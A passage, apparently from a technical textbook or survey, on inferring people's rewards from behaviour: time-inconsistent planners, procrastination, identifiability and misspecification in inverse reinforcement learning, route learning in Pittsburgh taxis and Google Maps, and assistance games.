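where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k = 1$, the \$100 is worth 3.23 in advance and the \$110 is worth 3.44, so it seems better to wait. On the day itself they are worth 100 and 55.

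The exponential discounting in the bus engine model can't produce this reversal. It multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each extra day of delay, so the ratio between the two discounted values never changes. Any other smooth discount function makes some preferences reverse.

Such a person's choices depend on whether they foresee the reversal. A *naive* planner assumes their future self will weigh rewards as they do today, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts their future choices correctly. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied both types in 1999. Lecture slides from Duke University (2024) define them with a simpler discount rule, in which a factor $\beta$ below 1 applies to all rewards after the present.

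Evans and colleagues build both planners by adding the delay $d$ to the softmax equations:

$$C(a;s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\,EU_{s,d}[a]}$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Both planners set $d = 0$ when they act, but they predict their next action, $a'$, differently. The naive planner draws it from $C(a';s',d+1)$, which treats the choice as it looks from today. The sophisticated planner draws it from $C(a';s',0)$, which treats the choice as it will look when the planner reaches $s'$, but it still discounts the result from today.

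Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 4, and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10. A doughnut chain has two branches, and the farther one is on the short route to the café.

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start | Value at the door of the far doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near doughnut shop | 4 | 0.80 | |
| Far doughnut shop | 5 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
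| Café by the long route | 9 | 1.00 | |

The naive planner sets off for the café by the short route and eats a doughnut on the way. Somebody who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the near doughnut shop. The sophisticated planner foresees that the short route leads to a doughnut worth 0.67, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go to the near doughnut shop instead of the café. If the café were worth more than 12, she could take the short route without stopping for a doughnut.

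### Work left until the last chance

In the book's procrastination example, an agent has ten days and can wait or work on each day. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1 and brings a reward $R$ the next day, but each day of waiting reduces that reward by 0.1. The ninth day is the last chance to work.

On the first day, a naive planner with $k = 2$ and $R = 4$ values working immediately at $-1 + 4/3 = 0.33$ and working tomorrow at $-1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45$, so it waits, intending to work the next day. It makes much the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the ninth, when there is no later chance. Working is then worth 0.07, slightly better than nothing, so it does the work. An agent that didn't discount would work on the first day. A sophisticated planner with the same $k$ would work on the second, because it foresees that if it doesn't work then, it will put the work off until the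 fifth.

Two observers watch the agent wait. Both know the costs but not the reward, which may be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8, and neither knows how noisy the agent is. The first observer assumes the agent doesn't discount. The second allows $k$ to be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and assumes an agent with a positive $k$ is naive. With two days left and the work still not done, the first observer gives a probability of 0.005 that the agent will do the work at the last minute, and the second gives about 0.2.

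The first observer is so sure that the agent doesn't care about the task because 0.5 is the only reward on the list smaller than the penalty for working. A careful planner with any larger reward would have worked on the first day. A very noisy one would have worked on about half the days, so it would hardly ever wait eight times in a row.

The second observer's figure can be roughly checked by hand. There are 40 combinations of reward and discount rate. Without noise, 24 of them would have made the agent work on the first day. Of the other 16, 12 never lead to any work and 4 lead to work on the ninth day, so the probability of work on the ninth day is 4/16, or 0.25.

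When the agent then does the work, the first observer has to rule out that the agent doesn't care, and conclude that it is extremely noisy and has a large reward. For example, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ and $R = 8$ waits on slightly under half of its days, because waiting one more day loses so little, and then almost certainly works at the last chance. The second observer barely changes its noise estimate. In the count without noise, removing the 12 combinations that never lead to work raises the average reward from 3.0 to 6.25.

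The first observer thinks the agent is about as likely to work as to wait on any given day of the next assignment, so the agent will probably finish it within three days. The second observer expects the agent to put the work off until the last chance again.

The second observer could be wrong about the cause, though. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) consider both optimal and sub-optimal explanations for the same sort of delay. Somebody may put off a task because they expect a better moment for it. If the observer's hypotheses include only naive discounting and noise, a person with a good reason to wait will look like a procrastinator.

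### Two doughnuts and one salad

Evans and colleagues tested whether people make similar allowances for temptation. Each restaurant on the grid described earlier gave one reward on arrival and another a step later, so some food could be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive path, which ends at the far doughnut shop, or the sophisticated path, which takes the long way round to the café. They had already seen two lunches that suggested the agent liked the café best, and they knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated the plausibility of four explanations, which the researchers had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated path, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for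 long walks.

The second experiment removed the background information, so the agent might be mistaken about which restaurants were open and might prefer one doughnut branch to the other. Thirty-one people explained the naive path in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one. The model and the participants had the same three leading explanations for each path, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. One person thought the agent on the long route had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

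Temptation did worse as an explanation here because it works only for a narrow range of values. In the example above, with a doughnut worth 4, a naive planner ends up at the far doughnut shop only if the café is worth between 6.4 and 12, and a sophisticated planner takes the detour only if the café is worth between 8 and 12. A false belief about which shop is open is consistent with a wider range of preferences.

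In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same agent choose lunch three times. It ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that allows for time inconsistency gave a 0.59 probability that the agent prefers the café, and this rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise. Of the participants, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café.

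With so few people, 54% is hard to tell from an even split. The result is still informative, because anyone who only counted meals would have chosen doughnuts. But it is evidence about how people explain behaviour, since there was no true preference for them to discover, and the participants and the model could share a mistake. Evans and colleagues assumed that people judge others well in simple, familiar situations, and said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

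### Can behaviour separate goals from planning?

Both observers of the procrastinator began with a short list of ways it might plan. Ideally, an observer would start with no list and learn both the agent's planning method and its reward from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

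They define a *planner* $p$ as any function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. All of a person's biases belong to $p$. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely, including what they would do in states they never reach, and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Here are five pairs that fit the agent who works on the ninth day:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Naive discounting with $k = 2$ | Finishing is worth 4, working costs 1 and each day's delay costs 0.1 |
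| Follow $\pi$, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any action that $\pi$ chooses, 0 for any other |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any action that $\pi$ chooses, 0 for any other |
| Reverse the sign of the reward, then discount naively with $k = 2$ | Finishing is worth −4, working earns 1 and each day's delay earns 0.1 |

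The planner that always follows $\pi$, whatever the reward, fits every possible reward, so we can't infer the reward from behaviour without restricting which planners we consider. Observing the agent in other environments doesn't remove this problem. A second environment was usually enough to determine the bus manager's reward, but in that case the planning method was known.

Results of this sort are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to favour simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue as follows:

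1. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for $\pi$, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
2. The second, third and fourth pairs in the table need only a program for $\pi$ and a few more instructions, so they are close to the minimum.
3. The fifth pair needs only the first pair and two changes of sign. It is about as simple as the first, although it reverses what the agent wants.
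4. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably well above the minimum, because it contains information that $\pi$ doesn't.

They prove versions of the first three steps for programming languages that can express the extra instructions briefly. They present the fourth step as a conjecture.

The conclusion depends heavily on that conjecture. In the proofs, two pairs are about equally simple if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, but a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit. The first three steps don't rule out that the true pair is the shortest and each rival is 20 bits longer, in which case the true pair would be about a million times as probable as each rival under the prior.

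Even if people really do act on goals, the true pair is at most a few instructions shorter than some rival pairs. The shortest description of how a chess program plays is its search method and the aim of checkmate, rather than a list of its moves, and the shortest description of a person's behaviour might likewise be their true planner and reward. But a rival pair can include that planner and reward inside its own program and use them to work out what $\pi$ does. The true pair is longer than such a rival if it needs much extra information to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

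Armstrong and Mindermann think there is a lot to add. People will pay more for chocolate if they have just thought about a high number, and a full account of their mistakes would have to record the size of this effect for every product and person. How much of the behaviour counts as a mistake is also a matter of judgement. In one study, people disagreed about which answers to a problem about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This is good evidence that $\pi$ doesn't contain the information needed to separate reward from bias, but it doesn't show how many bits that information takes.

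Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the same problem arises if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the second, third and fourth pairs, but a mixture that uses one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

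### Adding assumptions and evidence

Everybody judges what other people want, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. Almost anyone would immediately reject the last four pairs in the table, even though those pairs fit the behaviour exactly.

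The essay *Three anchorings* gives an example in which whether behaviour counts as a bias depends entirely on the assumptions. In each of three situations, a difference in one detail makes people pay more for some chocolates than for others, and the prices could be the same in all three. The first is clearly a bias and the second is debatable. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other is disgusting, and nobody would call it a bias to pay more for the delicious one.

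An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice making the last decision in a hand of poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but he is betting as if his are even better. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If the program she follows estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she seems to want the money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is low, she seems to want Bob to win. The observer still has to know that a quantity in the program represents her chance of winning, and that would be much harder to establish in a brain.

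Asking people what they want is easier than inferring it from their other actions, but their answers are also behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy $\pi$ would also produce the sentence "I meant to start earlier". An observer can use that sentence as evidence only by assuming that people usually say such things because they are true.

Tasks with known rewards are more useful. Suppose the procrastinator is indifferent between \$100 today and \$300 tomorrow. If it values money at face value, then $k = 2$. An observer who uses this $k$ for the assignment and ignores noise can conclude that finishing is worth between 3.8 and 4.85, because the agent would never have worked for a smaller reward and would have started at once for a larger one. This assumes the agent discounts effort in the same way as money.

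Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the agent's planner with a neural network instead of specifying its biases in advance. One version learned from tasks with known rewards, and another began by assuming that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy usually outweighed the benefit of flexibility.

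### Choosing what to fix

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes how all these observers must choose which of an agent's parameters to fix and which to infer from data. It calls the fixed parameters normative and the inferred ones descriptive. A forward planner $F$ maps a problem and a set of parameters to behaviour, and an inverse planner $G$ maps behaviour back to parameters. Applying $G$ and then $F$ gives the closest match to the agent's real behaviour within the chosen family of agents.

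| Observer | Fixed in advance | Learned from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, watching Zurcher | Discount factor, beliefs about mileage, good planning | Costs |
| Wu and colleagues, watching a forager | Structure of the task, nearly optimal planning | Rewards, beliefs about how the task works |
| Evans and colleagues, watching someone find lunch | Form of the discount function, list of planner types | Rewards, starting belief, $k$, $\alpha$, planner type |
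| Armstrong and Mindermann's observer | Only a preference for simplicity | Planner and reward |

Jarrett and colleagues accept that an observer must fix something about the agent in advance to learn anything useful. But they think most work on IRL fixes too much, since a reward function alone can't represent how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs are. In their own example, the agent incurs penalties for departing from its default actions and beliefs, and the observer learns how large those penalties are. The agent's belief updates can also depart from Bayes' rule, which the POMDP observers in earlier sections did not allow.

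Several of these parameters can often explain the same behaviour. *What are biases, anyway?* points out that "bias" covers mathematical objects of quite different types. Somebody who avoids the dentist may have a mistaken belief about pain, a high $k$ or a rule of never making appointments, and their response to a reassuring leaflet would depend on which it was.

### How much damage a wrong model does

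Misunderstanding how a person plans can lead to harmful advice as well as inaccurate estimates. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models people as making decisions with two systems, as much of behavioural economics does. An observer who treated such a person as a rational actor could infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that left the person worse off. Adapting the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to the two systems corrected this. In the doughnut example, a helper who only counted meals might suggest an even closer doughnut shop to a person who was taking a longer route to avoid one.

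In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) changed the equations of an MDP to produce different kinds of irrational agent. They found that treating a systematically irrational agent as a noisy optimiser could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. But if the observer modelled the irrationality correctly, the agent's behaviour could reveal more about its reward than optimal behaviour would. In one of their examples, a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward it prefers.

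The procrastinator's actions are informative for the same reason. An optimal agent works on the first day for any reward above 1, so we learn little about how much it values the reward from seeing it work promptly. For the naive planner with a known $k$ of 2, we could infer the reward to within about a point.

People never fit a model exactly, so we need to know how accurate the model has to be. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under some further assumptions, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worthwhile.

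Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the worst case in more detail. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models, including strict optimality and softmax choice, before the observer draws false conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large ones.

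*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that most models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities. The discount factor matters because of potential shaping, which the observer of the bus manager could not detect. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the true one is 0.98, and one state has a potential of 1,000. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty for leaving that state cancels the reward for entering it, so the observer treats the shaped and unshaped rewards as equivalent. With a factor of 0.98, each visit leaves a bonus of $(0.99 - 0.98) \times 1000 = 10$. A large enough potential can make this bonus outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

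These theorems cover every reward that the observer's method can't exclude, including strange ones. An observer who thinks huge potentials are unlikely, or who knows some of the rewards, as Rust did, is less likely to be misled. But the theorems do show that a good fit to behaviour doesn't protect the observer, since the shaped and unshaped rewards fit equally well.

### Shortcuts for acting and for explaining

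People also plan badly because good planning takes too much computation. Engineers face the same problem when they program robots, and they use shortcuts, so one might hope that a shortcut that works well for a robot would also describe how a person plans.

Suppose a diner always orders the chocolate dessert. The restaurant also has a mystery dessert, which will turn out to be either one she values at 20 or one she values at 0, and she gives the first a probability of 0.3. An optimal planner would take into account that if she likes the mystery dessert, she can order it on every later visit. A *reward-myopic* planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, here one. This table gives the least that chocolate could be worth to her, given that she orders it:

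| How the observer thinks she plans | 2 visits left | 10 visits left |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| One visit ahead | 6 | 6 |

If she has ten visits left but plans only one visit ahead, an observer who assumes optimal planning will overestimate how much she likes chocolate, because the observer will mistake her failure to try alternatives for a strong preference. The book's model allows for both optimal and short-sighted planners, so its estimate of her liking for chocolate rises less as the number of visits grows.

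Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much computation an agent does along with its goals, rather than fixing the number of steps in advance. Their method predicted routes, the meaning of what people said and moves in human chess games at least as well as softmax-type models. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of the chess players' skill, which is some independent evidence that the budgets describe something real.

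A shortcut is good for choosing actions if it earns reward, but it is good for learning about an agent from its actions only if the agent makes the same errors. Naive discounting, for example, may be the right model of a student who puts off work before a deadline, even though it would be a terrible way to control a robot.

A shortcut in planning can be useful both for choosing actions and for learning about an agent from its actions. An *update-myopic* planner, for example, counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a few steps. It does well on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* cites evidence that it also fits how people play these problems.

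The update-myopic shortcut fails when someone is looking for a restaurant in a strange city. Suppose a visitor knows of a nearby restaurant worth 3. A few blocks away are two more, one worth 5 and the other 0, and the visitor can tell which is which by looking through the windows. An optimal planner walks over, looks and gets 5. An update-myopic planner who expects to have stopped learning by then values the trip at 2.5, the average of the two, and settles for the nearby restaurant. If most people would go and look, the shortcut is also bad for inference. An observer who relied on it and saw the visitor walk past the nearby restaurant would wrongly conclude that the visitor valued that restaurant at less than 2.5.

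## Learning what people want in order to act for them

Most drivers can pick a good route home, but few could say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a difficult turn. A route planner needs numbers like that, or something that works as well, and its designers can get them by inferring a reward function from the routes people already take. Their purpose is to recommend routes, so if the recommendations are good, it may not matter that the inferred reward is wrong.

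### Matching an expert's totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can do about as well as an expert without finding out the expert's reward function. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent and turns made, and that the machine knows the features but not the weights.

Suppose a driver's trips across town average 20 minutes and 4 turns, and a planner chooses routes with the same averages. If the driver assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and 0.5 to each turn, the average total penalty is 22 for both the driver's routes and the planner's. If the penalty for each turn is 3, the average is 32 for both. The planner's routes are as good on average as the driver's, whatever penalties the driver assigns to minutes and turns.

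The general argument is nearly as short. Let $f(s)$ be the list of features of state $s$, let $w$ be the list of weights, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t\, w\cdot f(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t f(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the expert's totals are $\mu_E$, then

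$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. We can choose the units of reward so that $\|w\|$ is at most 1. A policy whose totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's then earns within $\varepsilon$ of what the expert earns.

Abbeel and Ng find such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
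2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the MDP for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the machine picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Step 2 is a form of IRL, but Abbeel and Ng point out that the weights it finds may differ from the expert's.

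The guarantee is weaker when the features leave out part of the reward. If the only feature is distance from the kerb, a planner could match the average distance of a driver who always uses the middle lane by using the left lane on half its trips and the right lane on the other half. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the size of the omitted part of the reward.

They tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. In one style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision about 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the learned policy. In another, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned policy did the same and hit cars about as often, but its reward weights included a small bonus for collisions, even though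 the demonstrator had neither sought nor avoided them.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Many mixtures of routes can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most random one, on the grounds that any other would favour some routes for reasons that the totals don't support. When every turn has a certain outcome, as on a road map, this gives each route $\zeta$ the probability

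$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ lists the route's feature totals and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the drivers' average totals with the model's. If the drivers make 4 turns per trip and the model predicts 6, it increases the penalty for turns. It repeats this until the totals match, when Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards to get the expected traffic on each road, so it never has to list the routes.

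Suppose one road runs directly from A to B, another leads to a fork whose two branches both reach B, and all three routes are equally good. Under this formula, each route has a probability of one third. A rival model applies softmax to the value of the best route after each turn. It assigns one half to the direct road and a quarter to each of the other two routes, and it assigns different probabilities to the same routes in reverse. In Ziebart and colleagues' model, as in the bus engine model, having two good options is worth more than having one.

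But this goes wrong if the fork is just two ways round a traffic island, because the model still counts two routes and sends two thirds of the drivers that way. Transport researchers have developed several corrections for overlapping routes, which Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*.

Ziebart and colleagues collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states, and they described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and predicted the other 7,403, given where each began and ended:

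| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judging by road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each turn | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assigning a probability to every route, rather than predicting a single best one, also lets an observer use Bayes' rule to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. The observer could then warn the driver of traffic ahead without asking where they are going.

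### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied these methods to the whole world's roads, an MDP with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, all from one two-week period. Every guess at the reward requires new planning, and every destination is a slightly different MDP, so the cost of planning was the main obstacle. They reduced it in four ways:

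- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel.
- They merged road segments that have only one exit, where a driver has no choice to make, and split the most complicated junctions into simpler ones. This made training 2.7 times as fast.
- They started each calculation from the value of the best route, which ordinary route-finding algorithms compute cheaply. This made maximum-entropy IRL 16% faster.
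- They modelled drivers as making noisy choices for the next ten steps and taking the best route after that. With this change, training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate.

Even so, training the final model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

Barnes and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct only if it exactly matched the traveller's whole route. Worldwide, the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of car trips. A planner with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads was correct for 42.8%. The learned reward was correct for 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned planner. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of about 24%.

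Most of the gain came from a more flexible reward. For car trips in the nine areas, a reward with a few simple weights was correct 45.5% of the time. A reward with 360 million parameters, which combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, was correct 50.3% of the time. With that larger reward, the older maximum-entropy method reached 50.1%, so the new planning method mattered mainly because it needed less computation.

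A computer can recommend a route by looking up the stored reward of each road segment and searching for the best path. This search leaves out the noise used to model drivers' choices.

A route can match the one a traveller took without being a good one. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so some routes may match because the travellers had followed its advice. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't be the travellers' true preferences.

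*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two later studies. In 2023, Zhao and Liang applied adversarial IRL to taxi routes. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained a simple choice model to imitate this kind of network, so that people could read off the network's trade-offs. But because the simple model describes the network, it inherits any mistakes the network makes about the drivers.

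### When the roads change

Suppose every bridge in a town is narrow and charges a toll, and drivers will go up to five minutes out of their way to avoid one. A planner that adds a five-minute penalty for each bridge recommends the right routes. Then the council abolishes the tolls. Drivers who minded the toll will now want to use the bridges, but those who minded the narrow lanes still won't. Listing tolls and width as separate features wouldn't have shown which one drivers minded, because every bridge in the old trips was both tolled and narrow.

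One of Barnes and colleagues' examples, from Nottingham, shows how this can happen. The map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the map's penalty. The bonus improves the recommendations, but it doesn't represent anyone's preference. If someone corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the planner would send too many people along that road.

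In Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driving experiment, the learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road. These weights led to the right behaviour while the middle lane was open. If roadworks closed it, an agent using them would drive off the road rather than use either of the other lanes. The demonstrator had never left the middle lane, so the demonstration contained no information about what they would do if it were closed.

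Changing the destination causes much less trouble. A reward learned from trips to the airport can produce a route to the hospital, because the reward for using each road stays the same. This is one reason Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy, which would have needed separate instructions for every destination. But their regional models did less well outside the regions they were trained on. The bus engine example covered the theory behind such failures.

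Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only limited evidence on how learned route models perform after real interventions or on a different road network. They also point out that travellers affect each other. If a planner sends everyone down a quiet street, the street will become busy, and predicting that requires a model of traffic as well as a reward function.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

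A route planner can study millions of finished trips before it recommends anything. A robot in somebody's kitchen may have to start helping while it is still finding out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for this situation, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The person knows the reward function, which we can call $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a prior over the possibilities. The robot's aim is always to earn reward for the person. (It would be a mistake simply to copy the inferred reward, since a robot that finds out somebody wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself.)

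If we fix a model of how the person acts under each $\theta$, the robot faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's reward function. Its observations are the person's actions $a^H$, and after each one it revises its belief from $b$ to $b'$ by Bayes' rule, as the observers in earlier sections did. The value of the robot's best policy is then

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta,\,a^H} b(\theta)\,C_\theta(a^H;s)\,\Big[U_\theta(s,a^H,a^R) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

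where $a^R$ is the robot's action and $C_\theta$ gives the person's choice probabilities. To find them, the robot has to work out how the person would plan under each reward function. Its own plan therefore depends on what it expects to infer, and those inferences depend on a model of the person's planning.

The person also has a reason to teach, which ordinary IRL leaves out. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially thinks every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving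 up 0.02, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that solving a certain POMDP gives the best pair of policies for the person and the robot together, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But each action in this POMDP must specify both the robot's action and what the person would do under every possible reward function. With ten reward functions and five actions each for the person and the robot, the POMDP has $5^{10} \times 5$ actions, or about 49 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general formula for this number, and points out that the resulting policy is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. Also, nobody can program the person to follow their half of the plan.

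More recent work looks for easier special cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution to the game for cases where a single step can settle what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and both learn. Its algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee that the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn.

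### Acting, watching or asking

Suppose a woman comes into her kitchen wanting either coffee or tea, and a robot thinks the two equally likely. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. The robot can make a drink at once, wait to see which cup she reaches for, or ask her. She reaches for the cup that matches the drink she wants with probability 0.8. Waiting subtracts 1 from the drink's value because of the delay, and asking subtracts 2.5 because it interrupts her.

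| Robot's plan | Value if coffee has probability 0.5 | Value if coffee has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee now | 5 | 9 |
| Watch for a cup, then make a drink | 7 | 8 |
| Ask, then make a drink | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When the robot has no idea what she wants, asking is best and watching is nearly as good. When it is already 90% sure she wants coffee, it should make coffee right away. Watching first would only delay the coffee, because even if she reached for a teacup, the probability that she wants coffee would fall only to 0.69 and the robot would still make it. An observer who only wanted to learn about her would still watch, because what she reached for would change its estimate of what she wants.

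Now suppose she can send back the wrong drink and get the right one, which reduces the total reward by 3. Making a drink at once is then worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$ even when the robot doesn't know which drink she wants, so it should guess and let her correct it.

A common shortcut is to choose the action with the best average value over the possible goals, assuming that the goal will be known from the next step on. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a rule of this kind. If drinks could not be sent back, the rule would give watching a value of $10 - 1 = 9$, so the robot would keep watching until it was 90% sure and would never ask.

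Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides whether to ask a clarifying question about a request in ordinary language. A language model generates several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking.

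On a test of household planning, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. An earlier assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, while asking about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about 6 points better than one that always asked. In a question-answering task, it calculated that asking was often pointless when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Language models that reasoned without this calculation generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think. Another language model played the user in all these tests, so they don't show how real people would react to the questions.

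### Building a house in Minecraft

Most assistance games before 2025 had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than $10^{400}$, set in the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can also place and break blocks. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

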